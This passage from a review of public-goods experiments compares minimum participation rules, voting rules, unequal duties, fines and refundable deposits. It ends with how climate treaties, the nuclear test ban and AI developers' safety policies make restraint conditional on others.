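| Average contribution without an organization | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The easier rule did not produce more organizations. The three rates in the "any organization" row do not differ significantly, although with so few groups the test could miss a moderate difference. Contributions were significantly lower when three members were enough than under either of the other rules. The difference between the strict rule and the fallback could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

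A rule that requires fewer members helps only if players remain as willing to join, and in this experiment they were less willing. If players decided independently, a joining rate of 87 percent would explain why all four joined in 57 percent of rounds when all four were required. When three were enough, a rate of 58 percent would almost exactly match the observed results: three members in 33 percent of rounds and four in 11 percent. If 87 percent had still joined under the easier rule, an organization would have started in 92 percent of rounds.

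The payoffs explain why joining fell. When all four players must join, a player who stays out prevents the organization from starting and so can't profit from it. A player who joins earns 32 points if the others join too and loses nothing if they don't. When three are enough, a player who expects the other three to join earns 44 points by staying out. Purely selfish players who could not agree on who stays out would each join half the time, and an organization would start in only 31 percent of rounds. The Hamburg players started one somewhat more often.

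The strict rule has another advantage over a founding vote. In Kosfeld and colleagues' game, the threat to reject a three-member organization works only if some participants will give up money to carry it out. Nobody has to do that in the Hamburg experiment, because a three-member organization cannot start. The Hamburg groups had a full organization in 57 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent in the original experiment at the same MPCR. The comparison is rough because the original groups played twice as many rounds and paid a small running cost.

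Under the easier rules, free-riders who stayed out earned an average of 27.1 points when three members were enough and 27.2 with the fallback. The average player under the strict rule earned 28.2. These differences are not significant, but they suggest that someone who plans to free-ride has little reason to prefer an easier rule.

### Why a fallback weakens the pressure to join

A fallback takes effect only after the attempt to include everyone has failed, but the players know about it during that attempt. With a fallback, all four joined at the first stage in only about a third of the rounds, compared with 57 percent without one.

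Suppose a player knows that the other three will join at the first stage. Joining earns 32 points, and staying out earns 20 if there is no fallback. With a fallback, staying out earns 44 if the other three go ahead at the second stage and 20 if they do not, so a selfish player should stay out if the chance that they go ahead is above one half. Gerber and colleagues show that one way of narrowing down the equilibria leaves only those in which the first stage fails and three players join at the second.

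Holding out usually failed, because the second stage produced an organization in only about 30 percent of the rounds that reached it, significantly less often than when three members were enough from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players took the failure of the first stage as a sign that somebody meant to free-ride, and that those who object to free-riding then refused to join. The fallback also made the first stage less likely to succeed.

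Average contributions still came close to those under the strict rule, partly because three of the 16 groups with a fallback ignored the temptation and founded a full organization in eight or nine of the ten rounds. Those three groups founded 26 of the 56 full organizations under the fallback rule.

Because many groups founded three-member organizations, Gerber and colleagues argue that most of their subjects cared only about money and at most a third were strongly averse to inequality. They contrast this with Kosfeld and colleagues' results. Their classification is loose, because they count players who almost never joined as averse to inequality, and a selfish player hoping for 44 points would also stay out. Three-member organizations were also short-lived. In the round-by-round results for groups in which three members were enough, another round followed a three-member organization 49 times,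 and in 33 of those following rounds the group had no organization. Members may have tolerated an outsider's free riding only once, or they may have wanted to be the outsider themselves.

### Letting the players choose the minimum

In Hamburg the experimenters set the minimum number of participants, but sovereign states have to agree on one themselves. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries with a reason to free-ride would impose this constraint on themselves. In their model, countries choose the minimum before they decide whether to sign. Some but not all of them then join, and the minimum sustains the treaty.

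McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, explain why selfish players would vote for the minimum membership that maximizes the group's total earnings. If players vote before anyone knows who will be an outsider, each may expect the same chance of becoming one. Each player's expected earnings then equal the group's average, so each should vote for that minimum.

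They tested this with 72 people in 12 fixed groups of six, who played 20 rounds. Each player earned 10 points if nobody contributed. A contribution took 10 points from its giver and gave each of the six players an average of 4.5. In half of the groups some players benefited a little more than others, but the results were similar. In six groups every contribution produced points, so an organization of all six players was best, and each member earned 27 points. In the other six groups only the first three contributions produced any points, so the group earned most with three members, who got 13.5 points each, and three outsiders, who got 23.5 each.

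The players first voted on a minimum between one and six. For 60 seconds they could see one another's votes and change their own, and the number with the most votes won. They then decided one after another whether to join, while a screen showed how many had joined, refused or not yet chosen. Decisions were final, so the last players to decide knew whether the organization depended on them.

| | Every contribution useful | Only three contributions useful |
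|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which players chose a minimum of six | 72% | 26% |
| Organization started under a minimum of six | 95% | 71% |
| Rounds in which players chose a minimum of three | 5% | 49% |
| Organization started under a minimum of three | 67% | 47% |
| Rounds with any organization | 85% | 48% |

When the group needed everyone, players usually required everyone to join, and then everyone nearly always did. They succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent in Hamburg, even though McEvoy and colleagues' groups had two more players. This is probably because McEvoy and colleagues' players could watch one another join. Once five had joined, the sixth knew that anyone who refused at that point would destroy the organization and lose 17 points. In Hamburg, players chose at the same time and had to guess what the others would do. However, the 95 percent rate is based on only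 six groups. It also covers only the rounds in which a group had already chosen a minimum of six, so most of its members had probably shown that they wanted a full organization.

McEvoy and colleagues report that these groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum and compare this with an average of 60.5 percent in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 87.5 percent includes the 10 points that each player would have had without any organization. On Kosfeld and colleagues' measure, the share of the possible gains from cooperating, the groups earned 80 percent, which is still a clear improvement.

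Groups did much worse when three contributions were enough. They chose a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the organization then started in only 28 of them. McEvoy and colleagues found that in 29 of the 31 failures, a player whose participation was essential refused to join and took 10 points instead of 13.5, after voting for a minimum of three or more. In 18 of these cases the player had voted for exactly three, apparently wanting a three-member organization but not wanting to be one of its members. These groups achieved only about 32 percent of the possible gains.

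Groups also chose a minimum of six in about a quarter of these rounds, although the last three contributions were wasted. A member earns 13.5 points whether the organization has three members or six, so requiring everyone to join hurts only the players who would otherwise have stayed out, and a player who expects to be a member loses nothing by insisting on it.

McEvoy and colleagues attribute both the refusals and the votes for six to inequality aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player with an α above 0.58 would rather have no organization than belong to one with three members and three outsiders. A selfish player in a fixed group might also refuse, because giving in once shows the others that they can leave the work to that player next time. Players still often blocked profitable organizations in a later run in which no group met twice, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

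A group that chooses its own rules may choose badly. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups chose between a prisoners' dilemma and a "tipping" game, in which players behave differently once contributions pass a certain point. Groups did significantly better when they chose the tipping game, but many repeatedly chose the prisoners' dilemma because its potential payoffs were higher.

### Founding by majority

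A group can also keep the founding vote but remove the veto. An experiment at Waseda University in Tokyo compared unanimity with plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. The 270 subjects played in groups of ten, and each subject had 20 points. The MPCR was 0.4 and the running cost was 2 points in total, so the threshold size was three, as in the original experiment.

Under plurality voting, about 62 percent of the proposed organizations passed the founding vote, including every one with at least five participants. The odds of passing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 17 times as high as under unanimity.

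But fewer people offered to join under plurality. In the two versions with unanimity, 38 and 55 percent of the players offered in at least 15 of the 20 rounds, compared with 16 percent in the main plurality version. Organizations averaged three or four members under plurality and more than five under unanimity. The two effects cancelled out, so contributions and efficiency did not differ significantly between the rules. The largest organization under either rule had eight of the ten players. Burger and Kolstad's groups of ten, which also decided by majority, had similarly modest success.

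Offering to join is riskier without a veto, because a player who has offered can't be sure of stopping an organization that is too small. Under plurality, two of three participants can bind the third. The three then earn 23.3 points each while the seven outsiders earn 44 each, and a player who would hate that result can avoid it only by not offering. Some participants also risked losing money. A random draw settled tied votes, so if two people offered and disagreed, the draw could put them both in an organization that paid 15 points each.

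Plurality voting also makes free-riding safer. Suppose five of the ten players are sure to offer to join. Under plurality, they will almost certainly form the organization, and a sixth player would earn about 47.7 points inside it and 60 outside. Under unanimity, one of the five might object to so many outsiders and vote no. Such vetoes block many organizations, but the risk of one also gives the sixth player a reason to join.

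### Asking less of members

Under unanimity, adding an option with a smaller required contribution made agreement harder, even though a smaller contribution might make people more willing to join. In some of the Waseda games, participants could also vote for an organization that took only half of each member's points. All the participants then had to choose the same one of three options, and only about 10 percent of proposals passed.

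Dannenberg and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 500 students in Magdeburg, who played ten rounds in groups of ten. Unlike in the usual game, each extra point costs the giver more than the last. Contributing q points costs q², and each point pays 10 to everyone in the group. A selfish player should therefore give 5 points, but the group does best if everyone gives 50.

Under "full duty", each member had to give the amount that maximized the members' combined earnings, which was 5 points times the number of members. Under "half duty", each member had to give half that amount. Theory predicts that three players will join under full duty and six under half duty. Members would give 15 points each in both cases, because 15 is the full amount for an organization of three and half the amount for an organization of six. Including 5 points from each outsider, the group's total contributions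 would be 80 points under full duty and 110 under half duty.

In a third version, each member learned how many had joined and then proposed a minimum contribution. The lowest proposal became binding on all members.

| | No organization | Full duty | Half duty | Self-chosen minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of members | – | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Average contribution | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
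| Share of possible gains | 21% | 24% | 12% | 29% |

Halving the duty did not attract more members, and groups with half duty contributed significantly less than groups with no organization. The predicted growth in membership depended on a very small gain from joining. A sixth player who joined under half duty would earn 875 points, only 25 more than by staying out, while each remaining outsider would earn 1,075. Those 25 points were worth a quarter of a euro, and players were paid for only one of the ten rounds. Even a mild dislike of earning less than the outsiders would outweigh that gain.

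More players joined when members could choose their own duty. Players seem to have cared more about being able to keep the commitment small after seeing how many had joined than about having a low duty fixed in advance. This fits the Waseda results, where people offered more readily when they kept a veto. In Magdeburg, a participant who thought too many players had stayed out could propose a low minimum, which gives much the same protection as a veto but leaves the organization in place.

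But larger organizations made weaker commitments. Dannenberg and colleagues estimate that each additional member lowered the binding minimum by about 7 percentage points of the amount that would have been best for the members. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. Average contributions were only 2.5 points higher than in groups with no organization, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

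The lowest-proposal rule worked better when everyone had to join, with contributions averaging 22.1 points. In the published version of the study, Dannenberg and colleagues therefore conclude that their results confirm the pessimistic theories of coalitions.

*Coalition Formation and Voting in Public Goods Games* (Dannenberg, 2012) found a similar trade-off between membership and commitment when members voted on how much to contribute. Under unanimity, organizations were fairly large and asked for moderate contributions. Under majority voting, they asked for very high contributions but attracted few members. The voting rule did not significantly affect the group's overall welfare.

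### Matching the rule to the group

Requiring everyone to join has the best record when a group is small and needs every member. In *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, Dannenberg and Gallier list the main barriers to choosing good institutions as the institution's cost, any remaining opportunity to free-ride, and too few chances to learn. The strict rule removes the opportunity to free-ride on the organization, and it seems to need less practice than a founding vote. The original groups founded few organizations at first, but in Hamburg the number founded under the strict rule rose only slightly over the ten rounds, so most of the rule's success did not depend on learning. That would help parties who get only one or two attempts at an agreement.

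None of these rules worked well when a few members could provide the whole benefit. McEvoy and colleagues' groups blocked about half of the three-member organizations they had voted for, or wasted money on including everybody. In groups of ten whose members could adjust their contributions, a minimum they chose themselves brought in about half the group and did slightly better than having no organization. Majority voting helps mainly when there are already enough willing participants but one or two of them keep blocking the rest, because it doesn't persuade anyone else to join.

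The strict rule is more likely to fail in larger groups, for the same reason as the unanimous founding vote. If each player joined independently 87 percent of the time, as the Hamburg results imply, everyone would join in 57 percent of rounds in groups of four, 33 percent in groups of eight and 19 percent in groups of twelve. Letting players watch one another join might raise these rates considerably, as it seems to have done in groups of six.

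A larger group could instead require almost everyone to join. If players joined at the same rate, at least ten of twelve would join in 80 percent of rounds. But a rule that allows two outsiders would give each player a reason to be one of them. By the same calculation, this rule would do better than requiring all twelve only if the joining rate stayed above about 67 percent. In Hamburg's groups of four, allowing one outsider lowered the joining rate to about 58 percent.

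## What changes when members are unequal or compliance is not automatic?

In the original experiment, every player had the same endowment and MPCR, and members' points went into the pot automatically. Real parties to an agreement usually gain different amounts from it, and most can break it. When later experimenters made players unequal, those with the least to gain often rejected equal duties, even though nobody could stay outside the organization. When members could cheat at the risk of a fine, almost a third did, although cheating lost them money on average. Refundable deposits reduced cheating in the laboratory, but worked well mainly in agreements that everyone had to join.

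### An organization that covers everyone

In *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents* (Kube, Schaube and colleagues, 2014), no one could stay out and profit from an organization the others formed. The 282 subjects at the University of Bonn played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, all three voted on an organization that would bind all of them and cost nothing to run. If anyone voted no, all three played the plain game. Each subject therefore faced the same choice as under a minimum participation rule that requires everyone to join.

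Each player had 20 points. In the equal groups, all three players had an MPCR of two thirds. In the unequal groups, two "high-gain" players had an MPCR of 0.75 and one "low-gain" player had 0.5. In both, a point in the pot returned 2 points to the group. The organization took either 20 points from everyone or 20 from two players and 8 from the third. In the unequal groups, the low-gain player was the one who gave 8, which made everyone's earnings equal. In the equal groups, a random draw decided who gave 8.

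| | Equal players, equal duties | Unequal players, equal duties | Unequal players, lighter duty for the low-gain player | Equal players, lighter duty for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings with the organization | 40 each | 45, 45 and 30 | 36 each | 32, 32 and 44 |
| "Yes" votes | 95% | 84% | 91% | 54% |
| Implementation rate | 87% | 56% | 77% | 27% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 points | 18.2 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
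| Average contribution after a failed vote | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Average contribution in control groups that never voted | 10.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 10.7 |

All four versions pay every player more than the 20 points they would earn if nobody gave anything, so players who care only about money should always vote yes. With equal players and equal duties, players nearly always voted yes.

When players were unequal but had equal duties, high-gain players voted yes 96 percent of the time and low-gain players only 60 percent. If the votes were independent, groups would form an organization 55 percent of the time at these rates, which is almost exactly the observed rate. The one low-gain player in each group therefore caused most of the failures.

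These votes also help separate dislike of inequality from reciprocity, which the original experiment could not do. In Bonn, the experimenters had assigned the MPCRs, so nobody had refused to help, and a "no" vote could not bring in an outsider or win better terms. Some people therefore apparently object to the gap in earnings itself.

Low-gain players lost little by objecting, however. The average earnings that Kube and colleagues report imply that after a failed vote, low-gain players earned about 26 points and high-gain players about 27. By voting no, a low-gain player gave up about 4 points and reduced the earnings of each of the other two players by about 18.

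Fehr and Schmidt's model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. If nobody gave anything without an organization, a low-gain player with an α above 0.67 would reject equal duties. Their rough distribution puts 40 percent of people above that value, which matches the share who voted no. But with the amounts players actually gave, the threshold falls to about 0.3, and the model predicts that 70 percent would vote no. Kube and colleagues also asked subjects how small an offer they would accept in a hypothetical ultimatum game. Low-gain players who demanded more were more likely to vote against equal duties, but the correlation was weak (−0.11).

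### Does a lighter duty help?

Giving the low-gain player a lighter duty removed most of the objections. Low-gain players then voted yes 94 percent of the time, and high-gain players still voted yes 90 percent of the time, although they would earn 36 points instead of 45.

Average contributions hardly changed, because the organization formed more often but collected 48 points each time instead of 60. The lighter duty mainly changed who benefited. With equal duties, low-gain players earned 28.2 points a round, only 1.5 more than their counterparts in the control groups, while high-gain players earned 37.2, which was 8.5 more than theirs. With the lighter duty, both types earned about 34.

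A transfer between players could in principle do better than either version. If all three gave 20 points and each high-gain player then passed 5 points to the low-gain player, everyone would earn 40. Kube and colleagues suggest redistribution as a remedy but did not test it.

Unequal duties were unpopular when they did not make up for a disadvantage. Among equal players, those facing the full duty voted yes 48 percent of the time. They may have disliked the inequality, but they also had little to gain financially from the organization. These groups gave almost as much after a failed vote as the control groups did, so players earned about 30 points without the organization, while a member with the full duty would have earned 32.

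It is harder to explain why the players offered the lighter duty voted "no" about a third of the time, since they would have earned 44 points. Kube and colleagues think they disliked being ahead, and players who gave away more in a hypothetical task of dividing money with a stranger were less likely to vote "yes" (a correlation of −0.18). In Fehr and Schmidt's model, this dislike explains a "no" vote only if the player expects the group to contribute a lot voluntarily. If everyone gave everything voluntarily, each would earn 40 points, and a player whose β (the strength of the dislike of being ahead) is above one third would prefer that to earning 44 while two others earn 32. If the alternative is 30 points each, a player with any β the model allows would vote "yes".

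### One number for everybody

The Bonn players could only accept or reject terms that the experimenters had written. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, by Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), reports an experiment in which unequal players negotiated their own terms. The 500 subjects in Munich played five rounds in groups of four, with new partners each round. In the main version, the players differed in both endowment and MPCR, and the group earned the most if contributions totaled 300 points. The table shows what happens if each player gives 75.

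| Player | Endowment | MPCR | Earnings if everyone gives 75 points | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.4 | 245 | 45 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 165 | 45 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 265 | 165 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 185 | 105 |

Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation. Players first decided whether to take part, and those who did could exchange proposals for three minutes before committing themselves. With individual pledges, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, each participant committed only to their own contribution. With tailored commitments, as in the Kyoto negotiations, each participant proposed a list of contributions, one for every participant, and nothing was binding unless they all agreed on the same list. With a uniform minimum, which could represent a common carbon price, each participant proposed one minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound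 them all.

| | Individual pledges | Tailored commitments | Uniform minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who took part (binding agreements) | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Contributions, binding agreements | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Contributions, non-binding agreements | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Contributions, equal players and binding agreements | 41% | 58% | 57% |

(Contributions are shares of the amount that is best for the group.)

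Tailored commitments failed mainly because only 43 percent of the negotiations over them produced an agreement, though the successful ones reached 87 percent of the best amount. When all four players were equal, equal contributions were an obvious choice, and tailored commitments did as well as a uniform minimum.

A uniform minimum removes the need to negotiate shares. It also gives a selfish participant a reason to propose more. Suppose all four players take part and player A has made the lowest proposal. If A raises it by one point, each player contributes one more point, and A gets back 1.6 points from the four added. Nobody is bound to more than they proposed. When all four took part, they committed to 96 percent of the best amount, compared with an average of 89 percent for participants in groups of all sizes. Participants could go ahead even if a player stayed out, and their commitments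 were still large on average.

This seems to conflict with the Bonn result, since a uniform contribution also imposes an equal duty on people who gain different amounts. Player B starts with the second-largest endowment and ends with the lowest earnings. But B gains 45 points while falling behind the others by an average of 40 points more than before. B would therefore prefer no agreement only if B's α were at least 1.1, as it is for about 10 percent of people in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, compared with 40 percent for the equivalent threshold among Bonn's low-gain players. Rejecting the organization in Bonn also left everyone with similar earnings, whereas a failed agreement in Munich left one player with 200 points and another with 80. And a dissatisfied participant in Munich could lower the common minimum instead of stopping the agreement.

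Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that the number of parties may affect each kind of negotiation differently. In Dannenberg and colleagues' groups of ten, where the lowest proposal also bound every member, only about half the players joined. The Munich results also call for caution, because the uniform minimum did much better among unequal players (83 percent) than among equal ones (57 percent). Equal players were somewhat less willing to take part, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference.

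### Which players can afford to join?

When players differ, the threshold size depends on who the members are. *Endogenous Institution Formation for Public Good Provision*, a theoretical article in *The Manchester School*, extends the founding game to players who differ in wealth and in how much they value the public good. An organization can form only if each member's valuation exceeds a threshold linked to that member's contribution ratio.

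This is because, in the basic game with no running costs, a member gains when their MPCR is larger than their share of the members' total contribution. If two of the Munich players found an organization and contribute equally, each supplies half the total and needs an MPCR above 0.5. C and D would both gain from founding one together, but A and B would both lose. If one other player joined A and B and gave the same amount, each would supply a third, and an MPCR of 0.4 would be enough. Wealth also matters if members must contribute their whole endowment, because a rich member supplies a larger share and so needs a higher MPCR. Several different sets of members may meet the condition, and the model, like the original one, has multiple equilibria.

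In the article's second model, players decide one after another, which gives an advantage to those who decide first. They can refuse and leave the founding to later players who still have a reason to do it. This may be risky in practice. In the groups of six described earlier, where players also decided in turn and three contributions were enough, players whose participation was essential often refused to contribute.

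### Members who can cheat

In Kosfeld and colleagues' control treatment IF40+, members could hold back points, but every member who did so was fined. *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) studied fines that offenders sometimes escape. In its experiment, 160 students played in groups of ten, whose membership changed after every round. A player earned 8 points if nobody contributed. Each contribution took 7 points from the contributor and gave 3 points to each of the ten players. The organization formed if enough players joined, and a screen showed each player how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided.

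Three members were enough to make the organization profitable when compliance was automatic. When it was not, members had to pay about 8 points each for audits, which raised the minimum profitable size to six. Theory therefore predicts that costly enforcement will produce larger organizations and more contributions. The experiment also included a version where compliance was automatic but contributing cost 15 points instead of 7, to separate the effect of cheating from the effect of the cost.

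| | Automatic compliance, three needed | Automatic compliance, higher cost, six needed | Audits and fines, six needed | Audits and fines, all ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an organization | 96% | 62% | 54% | 88% |
| Average number of members | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Members who complied | – | – | 68% | 71% |
| Average number of contributions | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Earnings of members who complied | 14.7 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 15.5 |
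| Earnings of outsiders | 20.1 | 26.2 | 21.1 | – |

(Earnings are averages for rounds with an organization.)

Contrary to the prediction, groups made fewer contributions when they needed six members and relied on audits and fines than when they needed only three and compliance was automatic. Most of the drop came from cheating, since the higher cost and threshold alone lowered contributions by only 0.3, which was not significant.

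Cheating lost a member only 0.8 points on average, worth eight US cents. A member who withheld a contribution saved 4 points, after subtracting the lost return from the pot, but faced an 80 percent chance of an audit and a 6-point fine. The member therefore lost 2 points if audited and gained 4 if not. People who enjoy a gamble, or misjudge one, could easily take it. McEvoy and colleagues call the amount of cheating a puzzle and suggest stricter enforcement, which seems reasonable when the average loss is so small.

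The damage to the other members was much larger. In an organization of six, each member earned 10.9 points if everyone complied. If one cheated, the honest members earned 7.9, slightly less than the 8 points they would have had with no organization at all. An organization with the smallest profitable membership therefore becomes unprofitable for its honest members if even one member cheats. If each member independently complied 68 percent of the time, all six would comply only about 10 percent of the time.

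In an organization of ten, members earned 22.9 points if everyone complied, and the honest ones still gained if four of the others cheated. Requiring everyone to join did not make people more honest, but it reduced the harm their cheating did to the group.

It also produced a surprisingly high success rate for groups of ten. All ten players joined in 46 of 52 rounds, even though they had new partners every round and so could not pressure a persistent outsider. If players decided independently, each would have to join about 99 percent of the time to match this. Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of eight and twelve rarely got everyone to offer in the same round. The main differences were that McEvoy and colleagues' players could see how many others had joined, knew beforehand that nothing would happen without all ten, and did not have to pass a separate founding vote. Large groups may therefore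 have less trouble with size itself than with guessing what the others will do. The evidence is thin, though, because the 52 rounds came from only 40 people in two sessions.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

Enforcement cost little in the founding experiments. In IF40, each member of a full organization paid half a point, about 4 percent of the gain from full cooperation. Detemple and Kosfeld's fee was about 7 percent. In the experiment with audits, enforcement cost about 35 percent, and a cost that high can change which kind of enforcement people want.

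Kamei and colleagues had groups of five vote between formal sanctions, which were fines under a fixed rule, and informal ones, which players imposed on each other at their own expense. The groups also chose details of the formal rule, including what it punished and how heavily. Formal sanctions were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost, but when adopting them cost each player 5 points, a quarter of the gain from full cooperation, informal sanctions were more popular and more efficient.

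The difference makes sense because players must pay for formal sanctions up front even if everyone cooperates, while informal punishment costs nothing when there is nobody to punish. However, a majority decided for everyone in these groups, so nobody could avoid the sanctions by staying outside. The founding experiments gave players no informal alternative, and their success rates might have been lower if the organization had cost more.

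In groups that had chosen to fine people for keeping their money, about 71 percent of individual votes were for the highest available rate. Strict rules did not seem to put most people off, although 19 percent of votes were for no fine at all, which would have left the rule without any force.

### Deposits

Nobody can force a sovereign state to pay a fine after it breaks an agreement. McEvoy, in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, writes that enforcement must be effective, meaning strong enough to deter cheating, and credible, meaning that the parties expect it to happen. A deposit makes the penalty credible because the member has already handed over the money.

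*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) describes how this could work. The players first agree on what each should contribute. Each then decides, without knowing the others' choices, whether to pay a deposit into a neutral fund. If anyone fails to pay, the fund returns all the deposits and everyone plays the game without deposits. If everyone pays, each chooses how much to contribute, and the fund returns deposits only to those who contributed the agreed amount.

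The deposit must be larger than what a player would gain by cheating. If four players have 20 points each, an MPCR of 0.4 and an agreed contribution of 12 points, withholding the contribution gains a player 7.2 points, so a deposit of 8 is enough. If everyone contributes, each player gets 19.2 points from the pot and recovers the deposit, ending with 27.2. A player who cheats while the others contribute loses the deposit and ends with 26.4.

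Paying the deposit is also safe, because a player gets the money back if anyone else refuses to pay. If everyone else has paid, paying raises the player's earnings from 20 points to 27.2. A selfish player therefore never does worse by paying. Nobody paying is still an equilibrium, since one player cannot start the agreement alone, but players have little reason to choose it.

A small administrative charge weakens this result. Suppose the fund keeps 0.4 points of every deposit, even when the agreement fails. A player who pays while others refuse now loses the charge, so anyone who expects a refusal should refuse too. Gerber and Wichardt prove that if the charge is small enough, exactly two equilibria remain, one in which everyone pays and one in which nobody does, and that both are strict. Players then have to guess what the others will do, which they did not need to do without the charge.

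Deposits also limit how much members can promise, because they need money for the deposit and the contribution at the same time. In the example, a player with 20 points could promise at most 12.5, with a deposit of 7.5. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large project into steps, for instance yearly ones, so that members can reuse the same deposit after making each year's contribution.

The fund needs little power. It has to hold the deposits, check contributions and refuse to repay a member who has broken the agreement, and it can ask members to prove that they have complied. Gerber and Wichardt mention the World Bank as a possible holder. Refusing a refund is probably easier than collecting a fine, though a powerful member might still press the fund to return its deposit. The fund can judge compliance only if contributions are visible.

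Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested the mechanism in the laboratory in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. It achieved nearly full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to join, but was far less effective and sometimes disruptive when only some players had to join.

*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), a later experiment, found that deposits remained highly effective when players were uncertain how much the public good would benefit them. Deposits helped even when they were too small to deter a selfish player from cheating. Cherry and McEvoy think paying a deposit helps players coordinate, perhaps because it shows that the others mean to contribute. That would also help explain why small deposits worked while McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues' larger expected fines left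 so much cheating. Another possible reason is that a cheat is sure to lose a deposit but may escape an audit.

A deposit gives outsiders no reason to join. Suppose the agreement in the example could start with three members. Each member would earn 22.4 points, and the outsider would earn 34.4. The outsider would earn 27.2 by joining, so staying out would gain them 7.2 points, the same amount a member would gain by cheating if there were no deposit to lose.

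## Do governments and AI developers restrain themselves only if everyone does?

Governments and companies often make their restraint depend on what others do, but they seldom insist that everyone join. The Kyoto Protocol came into force without the United States, and the Paris Agreement remained in force after the United States withdrew. Three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made parts of their safety policies depend on what their rivals do, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026. Hardly any of this restraint is enforced by an organization like the one in the founding game.

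### Climate agreements without the United States

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate agreement that bound rich countries without setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, completed that December, set targets only for the richer countries. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, objecting that it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would harm the US economy. The first objection resembles that of a naysayer who refuses to be bound while others stay free. Any free-rider could make the second, and a government that cares mainly about cost also has good reason to talk about fairness.

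The other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol without the United States. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including richer countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of all richer countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36 percent and Russia 17 percent, so the remaining countries could reach the threshold only if Russia ratified. To keep reluctant countries in, negotiators gave Japan, Canada and Russia generous credits for their forests. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

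The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, whereas groups of four in the original experiment usually voted down an organization that left one player out. But Kyoto had a minimum participation rule instead of a founding vote, so after Russia ratified, nobody could veto it. It also required little of some members. Russia's target was its 1990 level, and its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so it could join without cutting anything and had spare permits to sell. Kyoto is therefore fairly weak evidence that countries will accept a real burden while a large outsider free-rides, though western Europe and Japan did accept one.

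The Kyoto Protocol had penalties, but countries could avoid them. A country that missed its target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period, and lost the right to sell permits. But no country had to accept a target for the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, left the protocol in December 2012, while Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets.

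The Paris Agreement took effect in November 2016 under a similar rule, which required ratification by at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55 percent of global emissions. The United States left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force each time. Members can tolerate an outsider more easily when membership requires so little of them. Each country chooses its own target and must report on its progress, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish members.

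Governments can also make only part of their restraint conditional. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to make that 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. The EU wrote the 20 percent target into law and never raised it to 30 percent.

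The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. By the end of 2025 several of them, including the United States and China, had not. The strict rule of requiring everyone worked well in experimental groups of four, but it has kept this treaty from taking effect for decades, and on-site inspections cannot begin until it does. Still, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025, so most governments refrained from testing even though the treaty was not in force.

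### What AI companies promise if their rivals behave

The leading AI developers publish policies on the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, the company would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

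Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The old promise was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who pushed for the change.

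Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two sets of measures can differ greatly. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, while it recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND.

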